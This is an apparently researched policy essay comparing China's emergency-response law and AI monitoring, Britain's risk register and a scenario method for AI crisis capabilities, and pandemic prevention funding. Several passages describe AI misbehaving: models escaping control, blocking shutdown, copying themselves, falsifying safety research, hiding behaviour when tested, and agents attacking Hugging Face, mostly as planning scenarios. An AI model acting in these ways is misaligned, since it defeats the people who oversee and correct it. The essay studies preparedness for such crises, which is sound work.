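China already has one law and one national plan for emergencies of every kind, and in 2025 its leaders began adding AI to them. The United States, by contrast, would have to work out its legal powers during an AI emergency. Much of China's system was a reaction to an epidemic, so it is an unusually direct test of whether arrangements shaped by disease can work for AI.

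### What SARS changed

Before 2003 China had separate plans for particular dangers, such as earthquakes and nuclear accidents. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, then infected more than 5,000 people in the country and killed close to 350, according to SMU City Perspectives, a Singapore university's website. Officials hid the scale of the outbreak for months, and in April 2003 the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Xue and Zhong write in *Turning Danger to Opportunities* that weaknesses in the old emergency system had hampered the response.

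That July the central government set up a group to write emergency plans. The resulting system is called "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is a set of written plans for different dangers and levels of government. The three systems are the laws, the institutions that take charge and the procedures they follow. China adopted its Emergency Response Law in 2007 and created a Ministry of Emergency Management in 2018. *The Disaster and Emergency Management System in China*, a policy brief from the Hong Kong disaster institute HKJCDPRI, describes SARS as the trigger for the reform.

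The new system still had trouble with early warning. The 2007 law banned delaying or concealing reports of emergencies. Yet in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the Hong Kong brief, most of China's plans also focus more on responding to emergencies than on preparing for them or recovering from them.

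### Four phases and four levels

The current national plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full, fills in the details of the law's four phases:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Local governments survey, assess and register hazards, such as dangerous sites and infectious diseases.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Agencies collect data and issue warnings in four colours, from blue up to red. A warning can be enough for officials to close workplaces, before anything has happened.
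3. **Response and rescue.** The organisation involved must act at once and report truthfully to the local authorities, who can requisition private property if necessary.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Governments compensate people and rebuild. After the worst events, national investigators establish the cause and who was responsible.

Natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies each have four grades of severity, which HKJCDPRI translates as especially serious, serious, relatively serious and common. In principle, a province leads the response to the two most serious grades, a city to the third and a county to the fourth. A higher level of government steps in if the event is too much for the one below, and the national leadership can set up its own headquarters.

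The plan's division of responsibility by territory suits floods better than software, because a flood happens in a particular place, while a faulty AI agent could be running in ten provinces on its first day. Under the plan, those provinces would either manage the event jointly or leave it to the national government. A county might also grade the event as "common" because only one local firm had noticed it.

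Two rules in the plan reduce that danger. Officials must immediately report any event that could grow into one of the top two grades, whatever its current grade. They should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. Both rules would be useful for AI if somebody recognises that a small software fault could be the start of something extreme.

Chinese officials would have fewer legal worries than American ones about shutting down a company's computers. The harder part for them would probably be getting an honest report from a company or local government with reason to hide the problem.

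### How AI entered the plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan on 25 February 2025. It was the first new version in almost 20 years, according to a newsletter from Peking University's Institute of Urban Governance (2025).

AI appears in it once, in clause 3.2.1, which calls for "comprehensive monitoring" of a long list of subjects, including earthquakes, infectious diseases, food and drug safety, unusual financial movements, network data security and 人工智能安全. The last phrase can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security", because Chinese uses one word for both. The monitoring is meant to find early signs of anything that might cause an emergency.

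Zhang and colleagues write that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters", but this overstates what is in the country's emergency response plan. The plan defines emergencies as natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order, and AI isn't mentioned under any of them. Cybersecurity and data incidents do count as accidents, and the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, coordinates the response to them. An AI incident would therefore probably go to that agency too.

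The plan also has a clause on preventing and defusing major risks "at the source", which mentions dangerous sites, infectious diseases and biosecurity, but not AI. Officials have an explicit duty to monitor AI, but not to prevent its dangers at the source.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. That September TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including model tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks, and use the same four phases and a four-level severity scale.

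On 15 September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. The 2024 version mentioned AI escaping human control as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The new version makes preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) describes the aim as avoiding uncontrollable risks to human survival and development.

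*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

It would be hard to say when such a situation had arrived. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. Somani and colleagues found much the same confusion among Western governments and companies, so the American-Chinese incident channel starts without a definition on either side. Framework 2.0 grades AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. But those levels depend on how capable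 an AI system is and how widely and for what purpose people use it, so they don't measure how bad an incident is.

China also wants to use AI to manage emergencies. Its draft five-year plan of March 2026 calls for AI to improve "early warning, command and decision-making", as quoted in The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). This could make ordinary disasters easier to handle, but in an AI emergency, officials might be relying on the same kind of system that had gone wrong.

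### The Venice statement

Some of the push for AI preparedness came from scientists. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks between Chinese and Western experts, held a three-day meeting in Venice. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao took part, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who co-wrote the account of the reforms after SARS and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, also signed the resulting statement.

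IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (8 September 2024) makes three main recommendations, which Gardels reproduces in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The first is for "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions". An international body would get governments to adopt a minimum set of measures, "including model registration, disclosure and tripwires". A tripwire is a level of ability that triggers an agreed action. Countries could eventually enforce the standards by refusing market access to those that ignored them.

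The second recommendation is for developers to show their governments that their systems won't cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. For the most capable models, governments could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before any further training. The third recommendation is for independent research funds that would eventually reach one third of all spending on AI research and development, a very ambitious target.

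The statement's signatories didn't regard preparedness as an alternative to prevention. Registration mostly helps officials know what exists, but a tripwire can stop a dangerous system from being built. China's law similarly puts prevention and preparedness together in the first phase, so a Chinese official can call for AI preparedness without giving up on prevention.

The drawback of combining them is that an agency can write a contingency plan, set up a hotline and report that the first phase is in place without making a disaster any less likely.

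### Frontier safety policies as the missing mechanism

Zhang and colleagues want to use frontier safety policies for the first two phases. These are plans, published by developers, that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards decided in advance. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its model gives real help with biological weapons, it will add stronger filters and better protection against theft, and hold the model back until both are ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

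The argument starts from a mismatch. China has an "established and institutionalized" emergency system, but its mechanisms for reducing catastrophic AI risk before an emergency "remain underdeveloped". Capability tests would provide the warning, and the safeguards attached to each threshold would provide the prevention. The paper matches measures to all four phases:

| Phase | Proposed measures | Existing example |
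|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds; warnings shared between developers; reporting channels to government; standard tests | An agreement between six American companies to share safety information |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular capability tests; checks on suspicious user queries; monitoring of data centres for AI systems copying themselves | OpenAI's detection of scams and malware campaigns |
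| Response and rescue | Rapid fixes; suspension of dangerous models; reports to regulators or the public | Google's pause on Gemini's images of people in February 2024 |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations without blame; revised safety policies; exercises based on past incidents | Blame-free reviews in the software industry |

The AI measures match China's emergency response system well in outline, but of the four under prevention and preparedness, only the safeguards clearly change the chance that an emergency begins. Reporting channels and standard tests help people detect a danger, but someone still has to act on it. The examples are also fairly mild. Google's pause followed complaints about Gemini's images, and it is little evidence of whether a company could contain a system that resisted being switched off.

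Zhang and colleagues say that frontier safety policies do little for the response phases, and they don't claim that these phases are ready for AI. Their argument still depends on the existing system being a sound foundation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government-affiliated institute, is less confident. Its report on AI safety governance describes defences against AI risks as still exploratory and traditional management methods as a poor fit.

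They also compare capability tests to the network that gives China early warning of earthquakes. An earthquake network detects shaking that has already begun, whereas a capability test is meant to find a danger before it does any harm, so the test would be more valuable if it worked. But test results may be less reliable than seismic readings, because AI developers usually run their own tests and a capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

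The claim that thresholds would trigger safeguards "automatically" is also too strong, because someone has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, often on ambiguous evidence. When Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule it out. Another company with the same results could have chosen to wait.

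The paper also does not show that these policies have prevented any harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policies work best for foreseeable, measurable risks and depend on companies keeping their promises. Companies have a mixed record of doing so. Of the twenty companies that agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put the policies into law. That is a fair response, but a law would need to settle who judges the tests.

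### Whether prevention has constrained a developer

China already has strong pre-release controls on AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before releasing public AI services that could influence opinion. Chinese regulators can therefore require developers to test a product and withhold it until it passes.

China's AI tests mostly cover risks other than catastrophe. The April 2025 assessment standard covers 31 risks involving content, discrimination, fair competition, individual rights and reliability. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A February 2024 draft told developers to pay attention to AI that could copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but Zhang and colleagues are still asking regulators to make tests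 for such abilities a condition of registration.

Zhang and colleagues name no Chinese developer that has had to delay or change a model because of catastrophic risk. Regulators may have put pressure on a company in private, but public evidence of such constraints is weak. In one survey, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't released the findings. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two as high risk. Zhang and colleagues mention no consequence for either.

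The clearest intervention came in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The computer emergency centre warned that it could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, but placed no restrictions on its developers.

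Even the reform that Zhang and colleagues propose might come too late for loss of control, because a company registers a model only when it wants to offer it to the public, after any internal use. A Chinese registration rule also can't control what people abroad do with openly published model weights. Framework 2.0 recognises that criminals could misuse open models, but Sheehan and Singer find its technical remedies unsatisfying.

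Some Chinese writers want AI controls to begin earlier. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, invokes an AI "Chernobyl" to argue that current controls address processes and outcomes but neglect the sources of risk. Weng proposes safety thresholds, designs that assume the worst case, and backup systems in case a safeguard fails.

China could probably turn such ideas into rules faster than most countries. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. But Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still puts developing AI ahead of addressing its risks, both in speeches and in practice. A capability test that could halt a leading company's next training run would directly conflict with that priority.

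## The British risk register and planning for unknown AI crises

China's national plan calls for officials to watch for AI emergencies but doesn't describe any. Britain plans for other dangers in more detail, using a risk register, a ranked list of possible emergencies. Officials write a scenario for each emergency and estimate how likely and how harmful it is. Other governments admired the system, but it failed badly in a pandemic, the kind of emergency officials had ranked highest.

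### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, the opening speaker recalled a senior official saying that governments around the world saw the British risk assessment as a gold standard. The advice was that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the debate in January 2023, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in Britain.

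The *Module 1 report* of the official COVID-19 inquiry (Hallett, 2024) concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government had a single pandemic strategy, written for influenza in 2011, and virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the consequences. People could pass on COVID-19 before they felt ill, but Britain had no testing and contact-tracing system that it could expand quickly.

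A better scenario would have fixed only part of this. Hallett also found that the planning bodies were confusingly complex, that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion, and that the government hadn't learned enough from its own exercises. But the reliance on one scenario, a theme of the report according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, made the other faults harder to notice. The inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case for each risk, include long-term risks, and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with one. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given similar advice about scenarios in 2023.

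The government has accepted some of this. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, such as through the air or by insect bites. That is an improvement, but planning that varies only the route would still group influenza with COVID-19, because both are respiratory diseases. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing its whole method to "consider multiple risk-scenarios", and will make changes from 2027, about two and a half years after the inquiry asked for them.

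### How officials rank risks

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess each risk. They write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". They score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), considering deaths, essential services, the economy and several other kinds of harm. They score likelihood from 1 (below 0.2 per cent) to 5 (above 25 per cent). A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood (5 to 25 per cent), which puts it among the most serious of the 95 risks.

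For the register, officials assess malicious risks such as terrorism and cyberattack over two years, and accidents and natural hazards over five. Critics often say that the register has a two-year horizon, which is true only of the malicious risks. An AI system that nobody controls doesn't fit either group very well.

The horizon matters because AI changes quickly and governments take a long time to prepare. A two-year window for the August 2023 edition would have ended in August 2025, eleven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A five-year window would have covered the date of the attack, but officials would still have had to think of the possibility. Even five years is short for a government that must first pass a law, set up an agency and train its staff.

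Mengesha and colleagues add that the classified assessment behind the register leaves out risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The public guide doesn't mention this threshold. It would exclude an AI catastrophe only if officials thought the likelihood was lower than that, and even fairly sceptical forecasters put it higher. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast among people with strong forecasting records was a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about one in 20,000 a year, five times the threshold.

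An event like this would still rank low in the register. The same forecast puts its probability at about 0.024 per cent over five years, which falls in the lowest likelihood band. Multiplying that by Britain's population of about 69 million gives roughly 17,000 expected deaths. A pandemic that killed 211,000 people and had a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening would give between about 11,000 and 53,000 expected deaths. The two risks are comparable by this measure, but the register would put the pandemic three bands higher for likelihood and score both at 5 for impact, because its impact scale has no level above catastrophic.

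This calculation is crude because the forecasters probably didn't think the danger was spread evenly over the century, and nobody can check their number. Officials also have to estimate the likelihood of an event with no history, and if they can't defend a figure, it is easier to treat the event as one of the "highly unlikely extremes" and not score it at all. In the same debate, a member of the Lords committee that studied the system complained of a bias against unlikely but very harmful risks.

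### AI as a chronic risk

The government published the current register on 14 July 2026, a day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Several new entries cover cyberattacks, including attacks on water companies, data infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these additions to the spread of AI.

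The UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. It assesses 26 such risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, replied in a written answer that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk, and that the technology department kept its own register of AI risks.

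Classifying AI as a chronic risk makes sense for job losses or declining trust in what people see online, but not for an AI agent that breaks into computers over a weekend. Climate change is also on the chronic list, but the main register has separate entries for floods and heatwaves, the sudden events that climate change makes worse. The register has no equivalent entry for loss of control over AI.

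The government can fairly argue that it doesn't need a separate plan for every risk, because it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and crowded hospitals. A hospital needs the same generators whether an AI agent or a storm has cut off its electricity. But generators don't help anyone find the agent or stop it from attacking the next hospital.

In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain would prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

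### Eight scenarios for each threat

Another approach is to plan around what a government must be able to do rather than what is likely to happen. A Lords committee recommended something similar in 2021, when it called for general resilience instead of attempts to forecast separate risks, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. American officials had already derived a list of necessary capabilities from 15 planning scenarios in the 2000s, but 12 of the scenarios involved terrorism, so the list neglected other dangers.

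Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid that mistake by choosing AI scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible. For each of their four classes of threat (loss of control, power concentration, biology and cyberattack), they pick three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations. They then look for a scenario that fits each combination and, if several fit, take the most severe.

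For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has repeatedly improved its own design. The eight combinations look like this, with examples invented for illustration:

| Access | Harm | Self-improvement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Tangible | Yes | A laboratory's secret model takes over its data centre and attacks the power grid |
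| Concentrated | Tangible | No | A grid operator's AI causes a blackout and blocks attempts to switch it off |
| Concentrated | Intangible | Yes | A model falsifies the safety research that its developer relies on |
| Concentrated | Intangible | No | A ministry's AI adviser steers decisions without anyone noticing |
| Widespread | Tangible | Yes | Improved copies of a model spread across rented computers and disable hospitals |
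| Widespread | Tangible | No | Thousands of commercial agents react to each other and halt food deliveries |
| Widespread | Intangible | Yes | Improved copies flood public debate with convincing lies |
| Widespread | Intangible | No | Common AI assistants make so many routine decisions that officials can't take them back |

The other classes use different features. For biology, they are whether someone intends the harm, whether that person has legitimate access to the AI, and whether access is concentrated. Four classes with eight scenarios each should give 32, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another, perhaps because some combinations of features had no scenario.

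### Rating what a government can do

A capability, in this method, is an action paired with a target, such as containing a model that is in use or verifying who controls a data centre. Mengesha and colleagues list 65. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
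- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity grade, the highest of which is "existential".

The ratings don't produce a single ranking, because governments want different things. A cautious government might refuse any measure that could hurt bystanders, while another might care only about surviving the worst case. The method turns each preference into a rule and counts the scenarios in which a capability passes. Suppose, in an existential scenario, that naming a lead agency scores 2 for effectiveness and 1 for side effects, while cutting off a model scores 3 and 2, and that the response would fail without either. The five rules would treat them as follows:

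| Rule | What a capability needs to pass | Naming a lead agency | Cutting off a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | Relevant, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects no higher than 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects no higher than 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Indispensable, effectiveness of at least 2 | Pass | Pass |
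| Worst case | As load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios | Pass | Pass |

### What the pilot found

The researchers tried this themselves but ran short of time. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice and without an outside panel, and they say they consider the results tentative.

Coordination ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in most scenarios and rarely did harm. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, because coordination alone almost never ended a crisis. Mobilising institutions was decisive in one of the 28 scenarios (4 per cent), while containing a deployed model was decisive in nine (32 per cent), the highest share.

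Loss of control was the hardest class to prepare for. In some of its scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single gap would make the whole response fail. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each of the 12 right, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of getting them all right (0.9^12). The prospects may be better than this suggests, because the paper's definition of "indispensable" includes capabilities that matter only because other measures depend on them, and an incomplete response might still save many people. But the method is meant to set priorities, and a ranking is of little use to a government that needs nearly everything on the list.

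Biological and cyber scenarios looked easier to respond to, since governments could improvise more of the response from existing institutions. No capability on the researchers' list was indispensable for the scenario in which someone wins the race to build highly general AI. The researchers suggest that their list may have a gap, or that an emergency response can't solve this problem.

### Whether this avoids forecasting

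Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments can work out what they need without accurately estimating which risks are most likely, and they are partly right. Planners only have to agree that a scenario is plausible to include it, and two experts might agree on that even if their probability estimates differ a hundredfold. A British planner in 2015 could have seen that contact tracing would be useful against many diseases without predicting COVID-19.

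But that planner would have needed to vary the right features. A set of pandemic scenarios that differed in deadliness and speed, but not in whether people spread the disease before feeling ill, could easily have missed the difficulty COVID-19 posed. Choosing the features means judging what might matter in the future, and planners can get that wrong just as they can get a forecast wrong.

Counting scenarios equally also gives each class a weight, even if nobody chose it. The ranking of capabilities can therefore change with how the researchers divide the classes, without any new evidence about AI. Suppose one capability is useful only in the eight loss-of-control scenarios, and another is useful in three of the eight scenarios in every class. The first scores 8 out of 32, or 25 per cent, and the second scores 12 out of 32, or 37.5 per cent. If the researchers had split loss of control into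 accidents and deliberate resistance, with eight scenarios each, the first would score 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent, and overtake the second, which would stay at 37.5 per cent.

The researchers acknowledge that their library is a design choice and that leaving out weights is not neutral. They compared it with five possible futures that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026. Every scenario is possible in at least two of those futures, but the library fits a future of very fast progress much better than one of slow progress, in which only about 14 per cent of the scenarios are possible. An official who expected slow progress could reasonably object to purchases based on this library.

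The likelihood of a crisis also matters when the government decides what to fund. Deciding who is in charge of each kind of AI crisis costs almost nothing, so it's worth doing even if the crisis is improbable. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting there, and note that no British body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. The power and equipment to cut off AI systems across the country would cost far more and could do harm if misused. A finance minister would want to know how likely Britain was to need them before approving the money.

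The method would be most useful for checking the plans Britain already has. The Cabinet Office periodically assesses 23 national response capabilities, and in 2026 a dedicated team challenged the results for the first time. But the Cabinet Office measures these capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so officials could rate all 23 as adequate without asking whether anyone could stop a runaway AI agent. Adding a few varied AI scenarios to the assessment would expose gaps, and officials wouldn't first have to agree on how likely each scenario is.

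## Prevention and preparedness in pandemic policy

Adding AI scenarios to Britain's plans would help officials cope with a crisis but wouldn't make one less likely. Most pandemic planning has the same limit. Some critics fear that preparedness for AI catastrophes will crowd out prevention. Governments' record on pandemics is a good test of whether this happens, because they have long been able to fund both preventing outbreaks and fighting them.

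### The price of stopping spillover

Most pandemics began with spillover, when a virus passes from an animal to a person. It can happen where people clear forests, hunt and sell wild animals, or keep livestock close to wildlife. Cutting a forest into patches lengthens its edges, where people and farm animals meet bats and monkeys. Preventing spillover means making these contacts rarer or safer. Detection and containment usually start after somebody is already ill.

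Dobson, Pimm and colleagues estimated in July 2020 what a worldwide prevention programme would cost each year:

| Measure | Annual cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the wild meat trade in China | $19.4 billion | Preventing spillover |
| Halving deforestation | $1.5–9.6 billion | Preventing spillover |
| Biosecurity on livestock farms | $476–852 million | Preventing spillover |
| Monitoring the wildlife trade | $250–750 million | Preventing spillover, through surveillance |
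| Finding unknown animal viruses | $120–340 million | Surveillance |
| Early detection and control of outbreaks | $217–279 million | Detection and containment |
| Total | $22.0–31.2 billion | |

They put the damage from COVID-19 at $8.1 trillion to $15.8 trillion, counting lost output and a money value for each death. Prevention pays for itself if the damage, multiplied by the fall in the yearly chance of a pandemic, is at least as large as the cost. In their main example the cost is $30.7 billion and the damage is $11.5 trillion:

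required fall in yearly probability = $30.7 billion ÷ $11.5 trillion = 0.0027

If a pandemic this bad happens once a century on average, its yearly probability is 0.01, so the programme would have to reduce the risk by about 27 per cent. Other assumptions gave results from 12 to 76 per cent.

Nobody knows whether prevention could achieve what it would need to. Brazil reduced deforestation in the Amazon by 70 per cent between 2005 and 2012 while growing more soy, so governments can save forests at a tolerable price, but no one can say how many outbreaks that prevented. Dobson and colleagues call their work "no more than a sketch". The paper discloses that one of them sat on the board of the Global Virome Project, a plan to catalogue animal viruses. That project's budget supplied one line of the paper's table.

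*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises the paper's opening claim that two new viruses a year have spilled over into people for a century. The source of that claim counted viruses by the date scientists discovered them, which depends partly on how hard they looked. The objection weakens the argument that spillover is becoming more common, but it doesn't change the cost of a pandemic.

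Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022), in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, based their estimates on every new animal virus since 1918 that had killed at least ten people, rather than on COVID-19 alone. Scaled to today's population, these outbreaks imply an average of 3.3 million deaths a year. They value each life at between $107,000 and $6.4 million, which gives an annual loss of $350 billion to $21 trillion. They add $212 billion a year in lost income, which is probably too high because it assumes that each outbreak costs 0.6 per cent of world income. That figure comes from a study of pandemics, but 13 of the 28 outbreaks they counted since 1950 killed fewer than a thousand people.

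The Harvard School of Public Health, summarising the study, puts the cost of prevention at about $20 billion a year and describes this as less than 5 per cent of the lowest value of the lives lost. (The rounded figures give nearly 6 per cent, which hardly affects the argument.)

Leaving out the 1918 influenza affects the argument much more. The expected toll falls from 3.3 million deaths a year to 0.4 million, and the lowest estimate of the value of those lives falls to about $40 billion. A $20 billion programme would then have to prevent half of the deaths to justify its cost by lives saved alone. Bernstein and colleagues think excluding 1918 would be a mistake because rare extreme events do most of the harm, and they are probably right. According to *Infectious disease and economics*, the World Bank estimated that six major animal-borne outbreaks between 1997 and 2009 cost at least $80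 billion, or $6.7 billion a year. If all future outbreaks were that size, the full programme would cost far more than it saved.

But influenza usually reaches people from birds and pigs, so closing wild meat markets and saving rainforest would do little to prevent another pandemic like the one in 1918. *Responding to Pandemic Risk* (Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues) reports new modelling in which influenza is the greatest pandemic threat, with expected losses about double those from new coronaviruses. Farm biosecurity, the measure on the list best suited to influenza, costs less than a billion dollars a year. It may be the best value for money in the table, but this doesn't show when total cost is compared with total losses.

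Estimates of the cost of preparedness are just as rough. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* cites a UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimate of $10.3–11.5 billion a year for preventing pandemics and $30.1 billion for managing them. All these studies support prevention, but their estimates of its cost differ by a factor of three.

### Where the money and the law went

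The world's split between spending on prevention and preparedness is hard to measure because governments rarely budget for spillover under that name. Forests and pig farms, for example, usually fall under different ministries, environment and agriculture. The known budgets are tiny. Dobson and colleagues found that the secretariat of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, had $6 million a year and regarded animal-borne disease as outside its mandate. The South-East Asian network that enforces wildlife law had $30,000. No global agency was responsible for checking traded wild animals for dangerous viruses.

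The larger funds and reports concentrated on what happens after spillover. Bernstein and colleagues noted that a G20 panel on pandemic financing said in 2021 that it was considering only that stage. They also found that the 2020 report of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by WHO and the World Bank, didn't mention preventing spillover. Markotter and colleagues made a similar complaint about the World Bank's Pandemic Fund and the draft pandemic treaty.

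The final text of the WHO Pandemic Agreement does somewhat better. Under Article 4, each country is to carry out plans for prevention and surveillance that cover ten subjects. One is laboratory safety, and another is spillover, where countries should take "measures aimed at prevention at source" while protecting livelihoods and food supplies. Several of the others, such as vaccination and hospital hygiene, mainly protect people from infections that are already circulating.

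Article 5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement requires countries to address "the drivers of pandemics" but doesn't list them. Neither it nor Article 4 mentions deforestation, changes in land use or the wildlife trade. Article 4 recognises that environmental, climatic and economic factors may increase the risk of pandemics, and countries must "endeavour to consider" them. These duties depend on national law and available resources, and any later guidelines under Article 4 would be non-binding. The treaty sets a target for manufacturers to provide 20 per cent of their vaccines to WHO in a pandemic, but its prevention articles contain no numerical targets.

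One reason may be who would pay. A country that protects its rainforest gives up timber and farmland, while the whole world shares the benefit. China's wildlife farms employed about 15 million people before 2020, according to Dobson and colleagues. *Addressing Inequalities Toward Inclusive Governance for Achieving One Health* warns that indiscriminate bans on wildlife trade could deepen poverty. Under a firm but unfunded duty to prevent spillover, some of the poorest countries would have had to pay for a global benefit. Rich countries have causes of their own to address, but *The infectious disease trap of animal agriculture* observes that farm disease control has mostly targeted pathogens that have already emerged and has not addressed the growing demand for meat and other animal products.

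### Panic and neglect

Health experts call the usual pattern of pandemic funding "panic and neglect". Governments spend heavily during an outbreak, then lose interest when it ends, so they face the next one with expired supplies and unfilled posts. Sharma and colleagues attribute the cycle to politicians underestimating the risk, tight budgets, the difficulty of preparing for something hypothetical, and the temptation to let other countries pay for a shared benefit. COVID-19 added public fatigue and, in many countries, hostility to health measures.

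The belief that such pandemics come only once a century makes neglect easier. Modelling reported by Sharma and colleagues puts the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at about 20 per cent over ten years, or a little over 2 per cent a year. In Dobson and colleagues' calculation, a yearly risk that high would lower the break-even point from 27 per cent to about 12 per cent. But the prevention measures would still have to work against influenza.

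American spending after COVID-19 shows that even an enormous disaster may not lead a government to prepare for the next one. In March 2022, when the disease had killed almost a million Americans, President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years for vaccines, laboratories, surveillance and other defences against future pandemics. That December, Congress passed a spending law that created the White House pandemic office but left out the five-year fund and gave existing programmes only modest increases.

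Prevention goes through the same cycle. China banned trade in dozens of wild species during the SARS outbreak in spring 2003 and lifted most of the ban that August. From 2009 to 2020 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran PREDICT, which looked for dangerous animal viruses in about 30 countries and taught people how to avoid them. It cost $200 million over ten years. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* warned that American programmes of this kind depended on the government's changing priorities. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID.

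Governments neglected both pandemic preparedness and prevention, but they neglected prevention more. Preparedness is easier to show voters because it produces visible things, such as a warehouse of masks, while successful prevention means that a pandemic doesn't happen. Competition for money is too simple an explanation for this history, because if preparedness had taken prevention's money, it should at least have been well funded.

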